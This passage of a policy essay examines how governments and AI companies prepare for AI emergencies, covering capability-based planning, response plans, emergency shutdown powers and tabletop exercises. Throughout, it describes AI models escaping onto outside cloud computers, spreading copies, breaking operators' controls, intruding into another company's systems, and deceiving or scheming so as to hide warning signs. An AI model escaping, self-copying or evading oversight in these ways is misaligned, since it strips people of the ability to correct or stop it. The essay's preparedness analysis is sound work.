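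Even in the first situation, others have to believe the promise. Anthropic can change its policy with the board's approval, and it has promised only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. A rival that had slowed down in reliance on the old version could therefore get no advance notice of the change. Six months' notice before any weakening would take away some of Anthropic's flexibility but make the policy much easier to rely on. Competitors also need to see whether a company is keeping its word. Anthropic has promised a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review will not judge the results.

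OpenAI had said it would work with other laboratories on common standards, with or without government support. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start, because people can't correct or stop behavior they haven't noticed. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be or what a company would have to do to pass the check.

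To tell when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is easy to calculate, and OpenAI published its own figures over time to encourage others to do the same.

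OpenAI is right to want other tests besides perplexity. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could steer companies toward the kind of training OpenAI paused after the July incident. Companies could tell exactly when a model had crossed such a limit, but not how dangerous the model was. By contrast, Anthropic's biological threshold was based on a danger that people cared about, but nobody could tell for certain when a model had crossed it.

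## Capability-based planning and government response plans for AI crises

An if-then commitment covers what a company will do about its own models. If a model escaped onto computers the company didn't own, someone would have to find the copies, order the owners to switch them off, and perhaps persuade a foreign government to do the same. Companies can't do most of this. Some researchers want governments to prepare with capability-based planning, a military method of preparing for unknown enemies. Others have written plans for one type of AI emergency, usually a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

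### Preparing for more than the likeliest emergency

In the 1990s, the Pentagon mostly judged American forces by whether they could win wars against Iraq and North Korea. RAND analyst Paul Davis proposed an alternative in a 2002 report, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning*. Planners would start with a job, such as stopping an armored invasion, and vary the circumstances, for instance how much warning they had and which allies lent them bases. They would then choose, within a budget, the forces that did the job acceptably in most of these circumstances.

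Davis's method addresses one of the four differences between war and an AI critical period, the lack of a known enemy. It doesn't provide a planning staff or a commander. It also requires some knowledge of how well each capability works, which armed forces can gain in part by testing their equipment.

Britain's preparations for a pandemic show the danger of concentrating on the likeliest emergency. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, note that an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to expect a pandemic, but they had not prepared for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. Telling sick people to stay home does much less to stop such a disease. Mengesha and colleagues write that this made the response ineffective. That is too sweeping, because hospital beds and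 masks are useful in either kind of pandemic, although influenza drugs are not. A planner who had compared different pandemics might have noticed that mass testing would help in many of them, though this is easy to see in hindsight.

AI fits badly into the British system for ranking risks. The government's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. Experts disagree too much about AI for anyone to apply those cutoffs with confidence. The national register treats AI as a chronic risk, which avoids the problem but means the register does not cover a sudden AI emergency.

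### How the method works for AI

In a summer program run by Arcadia Impact, Mengesha and colleagues adapted capability-based planning to four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, the use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological threats, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

For each kind, the team chose three axes with two possible values each, giving eight combinations. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For example, a single company's system might damage a power grid before any self-improvement has begun. In the opposite combination, widely available systems that have improved themselves might weaken people's ability to make decisions together. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fit. Four kinds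 of crisis with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The axes are meant to make bias in the choice of scenarios visible. Of the 15 scenarios FEMA once used to identify the capabilities the United States needed, 12 involved terrorism. If every scenario counts equally, a capability useful only against terrorists appears to help in 80% of emergencies. A different team would choose different axes for AI, but it could at least see what it disagreed with.

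A capability in this method is a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute", which means cutting an AI system off from the computers it runs on. The team listed 65 of these. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then give two scores:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government improvise it in time, with no special preparation?
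- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it because nothing else could do the job?
- **Effectiveness:** From 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis).
- **Externalities, or side effects:** From 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who were hardly at risk).

Raters must write down their reasons before they give a score. If a capability isn't applicable, they leave the rest blank.

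### A worked example

In an invented example of containing compute, a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers at midnight. Its developer notices at 6 a.m. and tells the government at noon. On the third day, the copies start spreading to other cloud companies.

Raters look for the earliest moment when the government needs the capability, knows enough to agree to use it, and can reach the target. That moment is noon on the first day, so they judge effectiveness and side effects as if the government acted then. To judge whether the government could improvise the capability, they give it until just before the third day, when delay starts to make the response worse. If officials would need a week to find the right law and serve an order, raters conclude that the government could not improvise it in time.

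The raters then do the same for other scenarios. The ratings in this table are also invented. Severity runs from 1, a national crisis, to 3, a threat to humanity's survival.

| Scenario | Applicable | Deployable | Necessary | Effectiveness | Side effects | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model escapes to one cloud company | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Copies run in many countries | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
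| Criminals attack hospitals with a rented model | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Terrorist already has a pathogen designed by AI | No | – | – | – | – | 2 |

A government then picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which the capability meets it. The five rules below come from the paper, and the counts are based on the invented ratings.

| Decision rule | What the capability must satisfy | Scenarios |
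|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 2 or less | 2 of 4 |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness of 3, side effects of 2 or less | 1 of 4 |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, side effects of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | 1 of 4 |

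A minister who mainly feared harming bystanders would use the do-no-harm rule and might rank containing compute low. One who feared the worst scenarios would rank it higher. Both would learn that the government could improvise containment in only one of the three scenarios that called for it, so the legal work would have to start early.

The name "no-regret" is generous, because a side-effect score of 2 means significant side effects. A single judgment can also change the counts. If a rater decided that cutting off the first cloud company would cause severe side effects, the no-regret count would fall from two to one and the decisive-only count from one to zero.

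### What the pilot found

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the team rated each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues call the ratings limited and arguably underpowered, and say they consider the resulting ranking tentative.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. A government with only 11 of those 12 would still fail under the method's definition of "necessary". If a government had all 12, each worked 90% of the time, and their failures were unrelated, the whole response would work about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). To reach 90% overall, each capability would have to work more than 99% of the time. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the method's yes-or-no test leaves out partial success. For example, a government that shuts down half the copies of a model may gain time to find the rest.

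The raters thought governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentrated power. The gap was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), presumably because health and cyber agencies already exist.

Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if a larger study confirmed this, a government could start preparing before it had agreed on how much risk to accept. Arguments over that threshold can otherwise delay action for years. But four of the five rules accept an effectiveness score of 2, so a capability that is moderately useful in almost every scenario will tend to do well under all four. Under the decisive-only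 rule, which requires a 3, containing models already in use came first, meeting the standard in 32% of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions met it in 4%.

Starting with coordination, which is cheap, also conflicts somewhat with the need for 12 capabilities at once. A government that has only set up committees and hotlines may be no better able to stop an escaped model than one that has done nothing. Coordination is still a sensible first step, provided the government goes on to develop the other capabilities.

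### Ratings of things no state has done

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of whether a capability would work, or whether a government could improvise it, are informed guesses where no state has ever acted. This applies to most capabilities that matter in a loss of control. No government is known to have tracked down copies of an escaped model across several cloud companies. Adding more raters would show how far experts disagree, but would not correct a mistake they all shared. For example, the officers who drew up the first American plans for nuclear war largely agreed to count blast damage and ignore fire.

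The coarse scores are an advantage here because a score of 2 out of 3 is hard to mistake for a measurement. The nuclear planners' 90% damage requirements looked precise and led to the purchase of thousands of weapons.

The method has other limits that its authors state openly:

- It gives an order of priority without prices, so it can't tell a treasury how much to spend on each capability. Davis had made choosing within a budget a central part of the military version.
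- It counts every scenario equally, so adding five more cyber scenarios would move cyber defenses up the list.
- It assumes a generally competent government and doesn't check what any actual government can do. Cutting off compute, for example, is easier for a country that has the data centers.
- It doesn't specify when to act. A government could own every capability on the list and still argue about whether the emergency had begun.

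Scenarios also go out of date. The American scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revise their scenarios whenever agreed warning signs appear.

Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means judging 1,820 pairs, with up to five answers for each. The team wants several raters and suggests that language models could do some of the work once they have been checked against experts. Using models would fill in the table faster, but a civil servant who has to write down how an order would reach a cloud company by the third day will find that nobody knows whom to call. The people who would handle the crisis should therefore do at least some of the rating. The Arcadia team's summer program has finished, and without a written record of its reasons, much of what its members learned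 could be lost, as happened with the executive reservists.

### Plans for particular emergencies

Most other work on government response starts with one or a few emergencies and asks how officials would handle them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in detection, escalation and containment. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US federal government would handle three scenarios: a company loses control of AI that is automating its research, a foreign power steals a model, and a public model helps someone make a biological weapon. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) matched responses to different kinds of loss of control. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*,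 Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) described how the Chinese state is adding AI to the emergency system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics.

| Source | Who detects the emergency | Who decides | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Mainly AI developers, with little outside checking | Unsettled, since no clear threshold triggers an emergency response | Governments should consider compulsory reporting |
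| Wasil and colleagues | Company staff, government testers and intelligence agencies | The president and senior security advisers | The steps for the first 48 hours name no law that would let officials halt a company's work |
| Gruetzemacher | Outside the paper's scope | Automatic systems for accidents, national security officials for a hostile AI | New authorization rules, still to be written |
| Zhang and colleagues, on China | AI providers, by monitoring their own services | Providers at first, with the state's emergency system behind them | A binding general emergency law, with nonbinding guidance for AI |

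Detection depends heavily on the companies, which have a commercial reason to hope that a warning is false. To get around this, Wasil and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and that inspectors work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants. They also want a hotline staffed by people who would recognize an AI emergency, because in the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees don't know whom in government to tell. Each of these measures would create working relationships that would be useful even if the written plan turned out to be wrong.

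Officials would also need to know which warning signs to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies and proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. But a model that is good at deception will show fewer signs of it. Intelligence analysts can count an enemy's tanks in satellite images, but they have no comparable way to observe a model's aims.

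A response plan helps least against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that contain its trained abilities. Once a foreign power has copied them, nobody can take them back, so Wasil and colleagues put most of the effort into preventing theft.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher argues that an accident and a hostile AI need different responses. An accident, such as many trading programs reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, calls for a circuit breaker, an automatic cutoff that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when the stock market falls. A hostile AI adapts, so officials would need a planned series of escalating measures. They might begin by isolating a few machines, then shut down networks and data centers, and in the worst case cut off electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

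Containment is only the first step against a hostile AI. Copies may lie dormant on other devices, so switching everything back on before removing them would undo the containment.

Choosing the wrong response could do harm. If officials treat a hostile AI as an accident, they will reset the circuit breaker and let the AI continue, much as OpenAI restarted its agents in July 2026. They may also black out a city unnecessarily if they treat an accident as an attack. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and says the response should still function if they work poorly. That may be true of a circuit breaker, which can trip on a simple signal such as unusual traffic, but it is much less plausible for a decision to cut off a country's power.

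Officials are also less likely to order a shutdown if they think it will kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and backup power for the shutdown itself. Brian Jackson of RAND supports resilience for a different reason. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that damaging AI accidents may become routine, and that a country that limits the harm they do could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Backup power is also useful after an ordinary storm, so a government can defend the expense even if no AI crisis occurs.

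### China's emergency system

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding.

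In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese AI rules still mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers adopt policies based on if-then commitments.

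The Chinese state has shown that it can move quickly. After an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. But those organizations already answered to the state, and the software wasn't resisting, so the episode provides little evidence about whether officials could stop a system that a private developer wanted to keep running.

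### What governments had adopted by late 2026

No government appears to have published a binding plan for an AI system that people can't control, though some may have secret ones. China's general plan and AI guidelines come closest.

A draft update to the 2016 US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which Matthews explains in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, has six severity levels, from white to black. Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. This scale would suit an AI attack on the power grid, but a model that had quietly copied itself and done no damage yet could rank near the bottom, even though it would be easiest to stop at that point.

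President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing. Wasil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that government testers depended on voluntary access.

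A newer kind of incident prompted NIST, NSA and CISA to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. (NIST sets technical standards, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.) It covers cases in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and break their operator's controls. Under the guidance, developers should be able to block or shut down agents quickly, run drills, and assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in security. They should also notify the government, but all ten practices are voluntary.

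The definition works better for a developer than for a victim. It excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take, and Hugging Face could not have known in July whether anyone had instructed the agents in its systems. The agencies also recommend that developers set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, which would help victims more. With such channels, Hugging Face could have sent its evidence to every leading developer and asked each to check its own tests.

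On October 12, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Ministers would also explore changing a cybersecurity bill to cover loss of control. Britain tested its general readiness in 2026 by assessing all 23 of its national response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no one was responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would need.

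Several governments have made more progress on reporting than on response. According to Zhang and colleagues, California requires large developers to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI allows two days to report serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A report helps only if the office that receives it can find the cause and act on it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to an agency within 24 hours and that the agency then coordinate emergency containment where appropriate.

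Legislators have begun to consider stronger powers. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes emergency shutdown proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law by November 23, 2026. It asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. The House's rejection of the Treasury's rescue plan in September 2008 is a reason to settle these questions early, since legislators may refuse an emergency power they first see in the middle of a crisis.

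### Who would lead

In the United States, even formal leadership is divided. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must jointly set up testing of advanced models, in consultation with several other offices. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a simulated National Security Council committee recommended the response to a severe crisis. Such a committee can advise a president, but it can't run an operation hour by hour. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and a task force under the prime minister are all involved.

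Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis and checking which contacts in companies and allied governments would take part. This takes few resources and would produce some agreement on who decides. It would have helped during Hurricane Katrina, although a governor could still have objected.

But officials may not know at first which kind of crisis they face. When Hugging Face discovered its intruder, the possibilities included a criminal, a foreign state and an AI system acting on its own, and each might be a different agency's responsibility. Governments therefore also need one office that takes charge of any serious AI incident until its cause is clear, then hands it over or keeps it. That office would need enough staff to respond at night and the authority to demand logs from companies. It should also be able to order a short shutdown,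 perhaps for 48 hours, while more senior people decide what to do next. A short limit would make the power easier for legislators to grant and less damaging if the office used it by mistake.

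## Rehearsing AI crises: what exercises have shown

An office with the power to shut down AI systems for 48 hours would need to know whom to call at each company, and it could find out by rehearsing an emergency. The usual method is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which participants play their roles through an invented crisis. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security, which became the basis of CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Rich Girven, who works on such exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. The staff of RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* have now run hundreds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

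### How one exercise works

Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasts two hours and requires at least ten participants, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. Participants represent their assigned departments but don't have to imitate the people who hold those jobs. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

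In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Similar reports are arriving from other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. After participants question the expert, the facilitator takes them through their aims, options and the likely consequences, and asks what they would recommend to the president.

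The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have found that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and taken over factories, and they don't communicate. The group makes new recommendations, and the facilitator asks how its first ones look in hindsight. Some groups also work backward to what the government could have done before the crisis. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the second briefing is apparently the same whatever the group recommended in the first turn.

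A notetaker records each discussion. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all four runs, looking for the judgments the debate depended on, the abilities participants wished the government had, and the plans they wished someone had written.

Participants' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a fight near Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed an escaped AI system, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks. A government could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so participants also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers and protecting military communications.

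All four groups wanted to switch off the infected machines without switching off everything else, and they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, and foreign companies had made many of the robots. One group realized that by the second turn the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks it would need to organize a response. Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

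The emphasis on finding the culprit comes partly from the design, which withholds the culprit's identity in the first turn. The July 2026 incident gives that emphasis some independent support, since OpenAI and Hugging Face lost days before they found out whose agents were responsible. But Hugging Face shut out its intruder without knowing whose it was. The culprit's identity probably matters more to a president deciding whether to threaten China than to engineers defending a network.

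### Other AI exercises

Intelligence Rising is closer to a board game. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop advanced AI. In each turn, a team writes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies on a chart. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' moves together, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

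*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams constantly stole each other's models and research secrets, and the victims often discovered the theft only near the end. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories. When one side was about to win the race, the other often attacked to stop it from using its AI. Good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. Pausing development before AGI also often prevented a catastrophe, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this may be less realistic.

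The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington in which participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence suggesting that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later reports pointed to foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and that a plan covering every possible threat seemed impossible. He still thought such workshops were a valuable starting point, which is close to Eisenhower's view. One person's impression is weak evidence about the whole government, and agencies have published some guidance since.

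CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held the US government's first AI incident exercise with private companies on June 13, 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working out how they would share information and coordinate after a security incident involving an AI system. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), CISA kept the details of the incident secret, as is standard, but an official said it involved "threats we are seeing now". CISA was therefore rehearsing a more ordinary problem than a loss of control, which made it easier to invite the people who would handle a real incident.

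### Who took part and who was absent

An exercise builds working relationships only among the people who attend. The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 participants in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND, universities and other research organizations. One group consisted entirely of these officials, while another included only one.

Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. They don't mention anyone from Homeland Security, the department that includes CISA, yet participants turned to that department's list of critical sectors when they wondered which infrastructure to protect. They also don't mention anyone from AI, power or water companies, although participants noted that most AI talent works in the private sector and wanted to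 be able to call on it.

RAND ran its exercise to collect ideas, and analysts are useful for that. But when an analyst plays the Treasury secretary for two hours, the Treasury officials who would respond in a real crisis get no practice.

The absences are more serious in Intelligence Rising, because its players also have to imagine how other countries behave. Most of the groups were students, trainees, academics and think tanks. Four games were for AI companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't list government as a type of group. None of the in-person games took place in China. The researchers observed that players acting as China took AI safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States, but this may mainly show how educated Europeans and Americans imagine China. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president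 of the other.

CISA's exercise brought government officials together with companies that build AI, including OpenAI. The contacts they made would have helped an agency trying to trace the agents in July 2026, if the same people were still in their jobs two years later.

### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies also rehearse, but less is known about what they practice. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 9, 2026) reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through the political reaction to an AI catastrophe.

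Little of this is on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson didn't mention a public revolt or Congress. Anthropic declined to comment.

The rest comes from people Curi doesn't name. According to them, the planners think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut down AI quickly. The preparation is mainly a race to educate members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws passed after a disaster. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

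If the account is right, the companies are building relationships and drafting options for a political fight. That could benefit the public somewhat, because lawmakers who already understood AI might write a better emergency law. But the companies would be teaching Congress about a law meant to restrain them, so members would need to hear from others too.

Briefing Congress also doesn't help an engineer at one company discover that another company's agents have broken in. The companies may rehearse that situation too, since OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include it. They could make this clear by describing what they rehearse and whom they invite.

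### Evidence from hospitals and training

Large emergencies are rare, so researchers can't easily test whether preparation works. The United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, it had little systematic data for comparing programs. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of research on such exercises, found that publications stalled during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they would have been especially useful.

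Many evaluations ask participants what they think. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of those who rehearsed a pandemic in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were now better prepared, but no pandemic had yet tested this. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* offers somewhat better evidence, since countries that had exercised together reported that it improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

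Manchester, England, had a more direct test. On March 22, 2017, 108 health officials held a tabletop exercise on a new plan for distributing casualties among the region's hospitals. A week later, ambulance and hospital staff practiced the plan in real time, responding to an imaginary bombing and shooting at the airport. On May 22, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

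Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester, and interviewed 21. Of the 28 who attended the real-time exercise, 24 said it made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who attended the tabletop exercise said the same, and three of those five had also attended the real-time one.

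In the interviews, one responder described keeping operating-room space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise, and believed that this saved lives. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply. The distribution plan was still unfinished in May. Managers used it anyway on the night of the bombing, contrary to Eisenhower's advice to discard plans in an emergency, because the exercise had convinced them that it worked.

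Skryabina and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call it strong and objective, since it consists mostly of opinions from people who chose to answer a survey. Respondents who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher, but they didn't differ significantly from the others on 17 other measures, including how well they thought they had performed. The conditions were also unusually favorable, since the exercises were recent and closely resembled the attack. One participant wasn't sure the training would have worked as well after six months.

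Researchers know more about the discussion that follows an exercise. In an after-action review, which began in the US Army, participants discuss what was meant to happen, what happened, why, and what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 samples of people and teams. They expressed the benefit as an effect size:

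d = (average score with reviews − average score without) / standard deviation.

Teams with reviews scored an average of 0.67 standard deviations higher than teams without them (d = 0.67), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. This means that a typical team with reviews would do better than about 75% of teams without them.

| Samples included | Number of samples | Effect size (d) | Share of unreviewed teams or people that a typical reviewed one would beat |
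|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 75% |
| All except three very large results | 43 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 76% |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 71% |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the overall result as a 25% improvement, a figure that other researchers have repeated. Their percentages match a rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not a 25% higher score. Suppose crews average 60 points in a fire drill, with a standard deviation of 10. An effect size (d) of 0.67 would raise their average to 66.7 points, an improvement of about 11%. That is still a good result for a discussion that lasted 18 minutes on average.

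Keiser and Arthur combined 61 studies in a 2021 meta-analysis and found a larger effect, which Muñoz (2022) gives as 0.79. That figure covers attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as performance. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the second only partly counts as independent confirmation. Most of the research comes from the military and healthcare, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies. The tasks included resuscitating simulated newborns, navigating as a soldier, and making business decisions.

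The two analyses differ on who should lead a review. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that a facilitator roughly tripled the benefit, though very few of their samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did better when they led their own reviews.

### Events that nobody has practiced

These results apply only partly to an AI crisis. The studies covered individuals and small teams, which averaged about five people, and typically included about three reviews. RAND's participants generally play a scenario once, so they have no chance to improve on a second attempt. RAND's after-action reports collect participants' ideas and don't measure how well a group performed.

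The bigger difference is feedback. A medical team can see whether its simulated patient recovers, but RAND's participants never learn whether isolating a data center would have stopped the agents, because nobody knows. A review can still show them that they forgot to call an ally or spent an hour on the wrong question.

Keiser and Arthur found that reviews were especially effective when people had an objective record, such as a video, and AI companies now have records of real incidents. OpenAI could show new responders the alert of June 27, 2026, with only the information its staff had at the time, and ask whether they would stop the test. It could then show them what the agents did over the next three weeks. Responders might draw lessons too specific to that incident, but they would see what actually happened instead of consequences invented by a scenario writer.

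Skills also fade without practice. Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly (1998) combined 189 results on people who had stopped practicing a skill. The loss was close to zero just after training and reached a d of −1.4 after more than a year. It was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones, and managing an AI crisis is almost entirely a mental task. The studies of skill loss and of reviews measured different skills, so we can't subtract this loss directly from the benefit of a review, but a year without practice could plausibly erase that benefit. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* calls research on the lasting effects of reviews "meager". A two-hour exercise every few months is therefore probably better than one elaborate exercise a year, especially since the AI systems will have changed between annual exercises.

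### The designers' assumptions

A fair objection to exercises is that a game teaches people what its designers already believed. Designers decide who attacks, how quickly AI improves and, in many games, which responses work. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper about the results. They acknowledge pushing the story in particular directions, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unintentionally.

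The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, so that players would take rapid progress seriously. The facilitators thought players did come to see dramatic change as possible. But this shows only that the game was persuasive, and a game with slow progress might have persuaded them of the opposite. The fast schedule later proved more accurate than the designers' own forecasts. Their choice of companies was less accurate, because they gave the leading roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft while start-ups were building many of the best products.

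Participants' requests also depend on the scenario. Robot Insurgency groups asked for ways to shut down machines and for backup infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that proposals in RAND's exercise on AI and biological threats included better disease surveillance and early warning. A government that rehearsed only one of these crises would prepare only for that one. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across its scenarios, which should help, though RAND will have written all the scenarios itself.

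Defenders can reply that an exercise exposes missing powers and contacts even if its scenario is wrong. Whether the attacker is China, a criminal or an AI system, someone has to be able to tell a robot manufacturer to switch off its machines. Hurricane Pam and the British bank exercises didn't predict the later crises exactly either, but the planners identified the lack of buses and the gaps in banking law.

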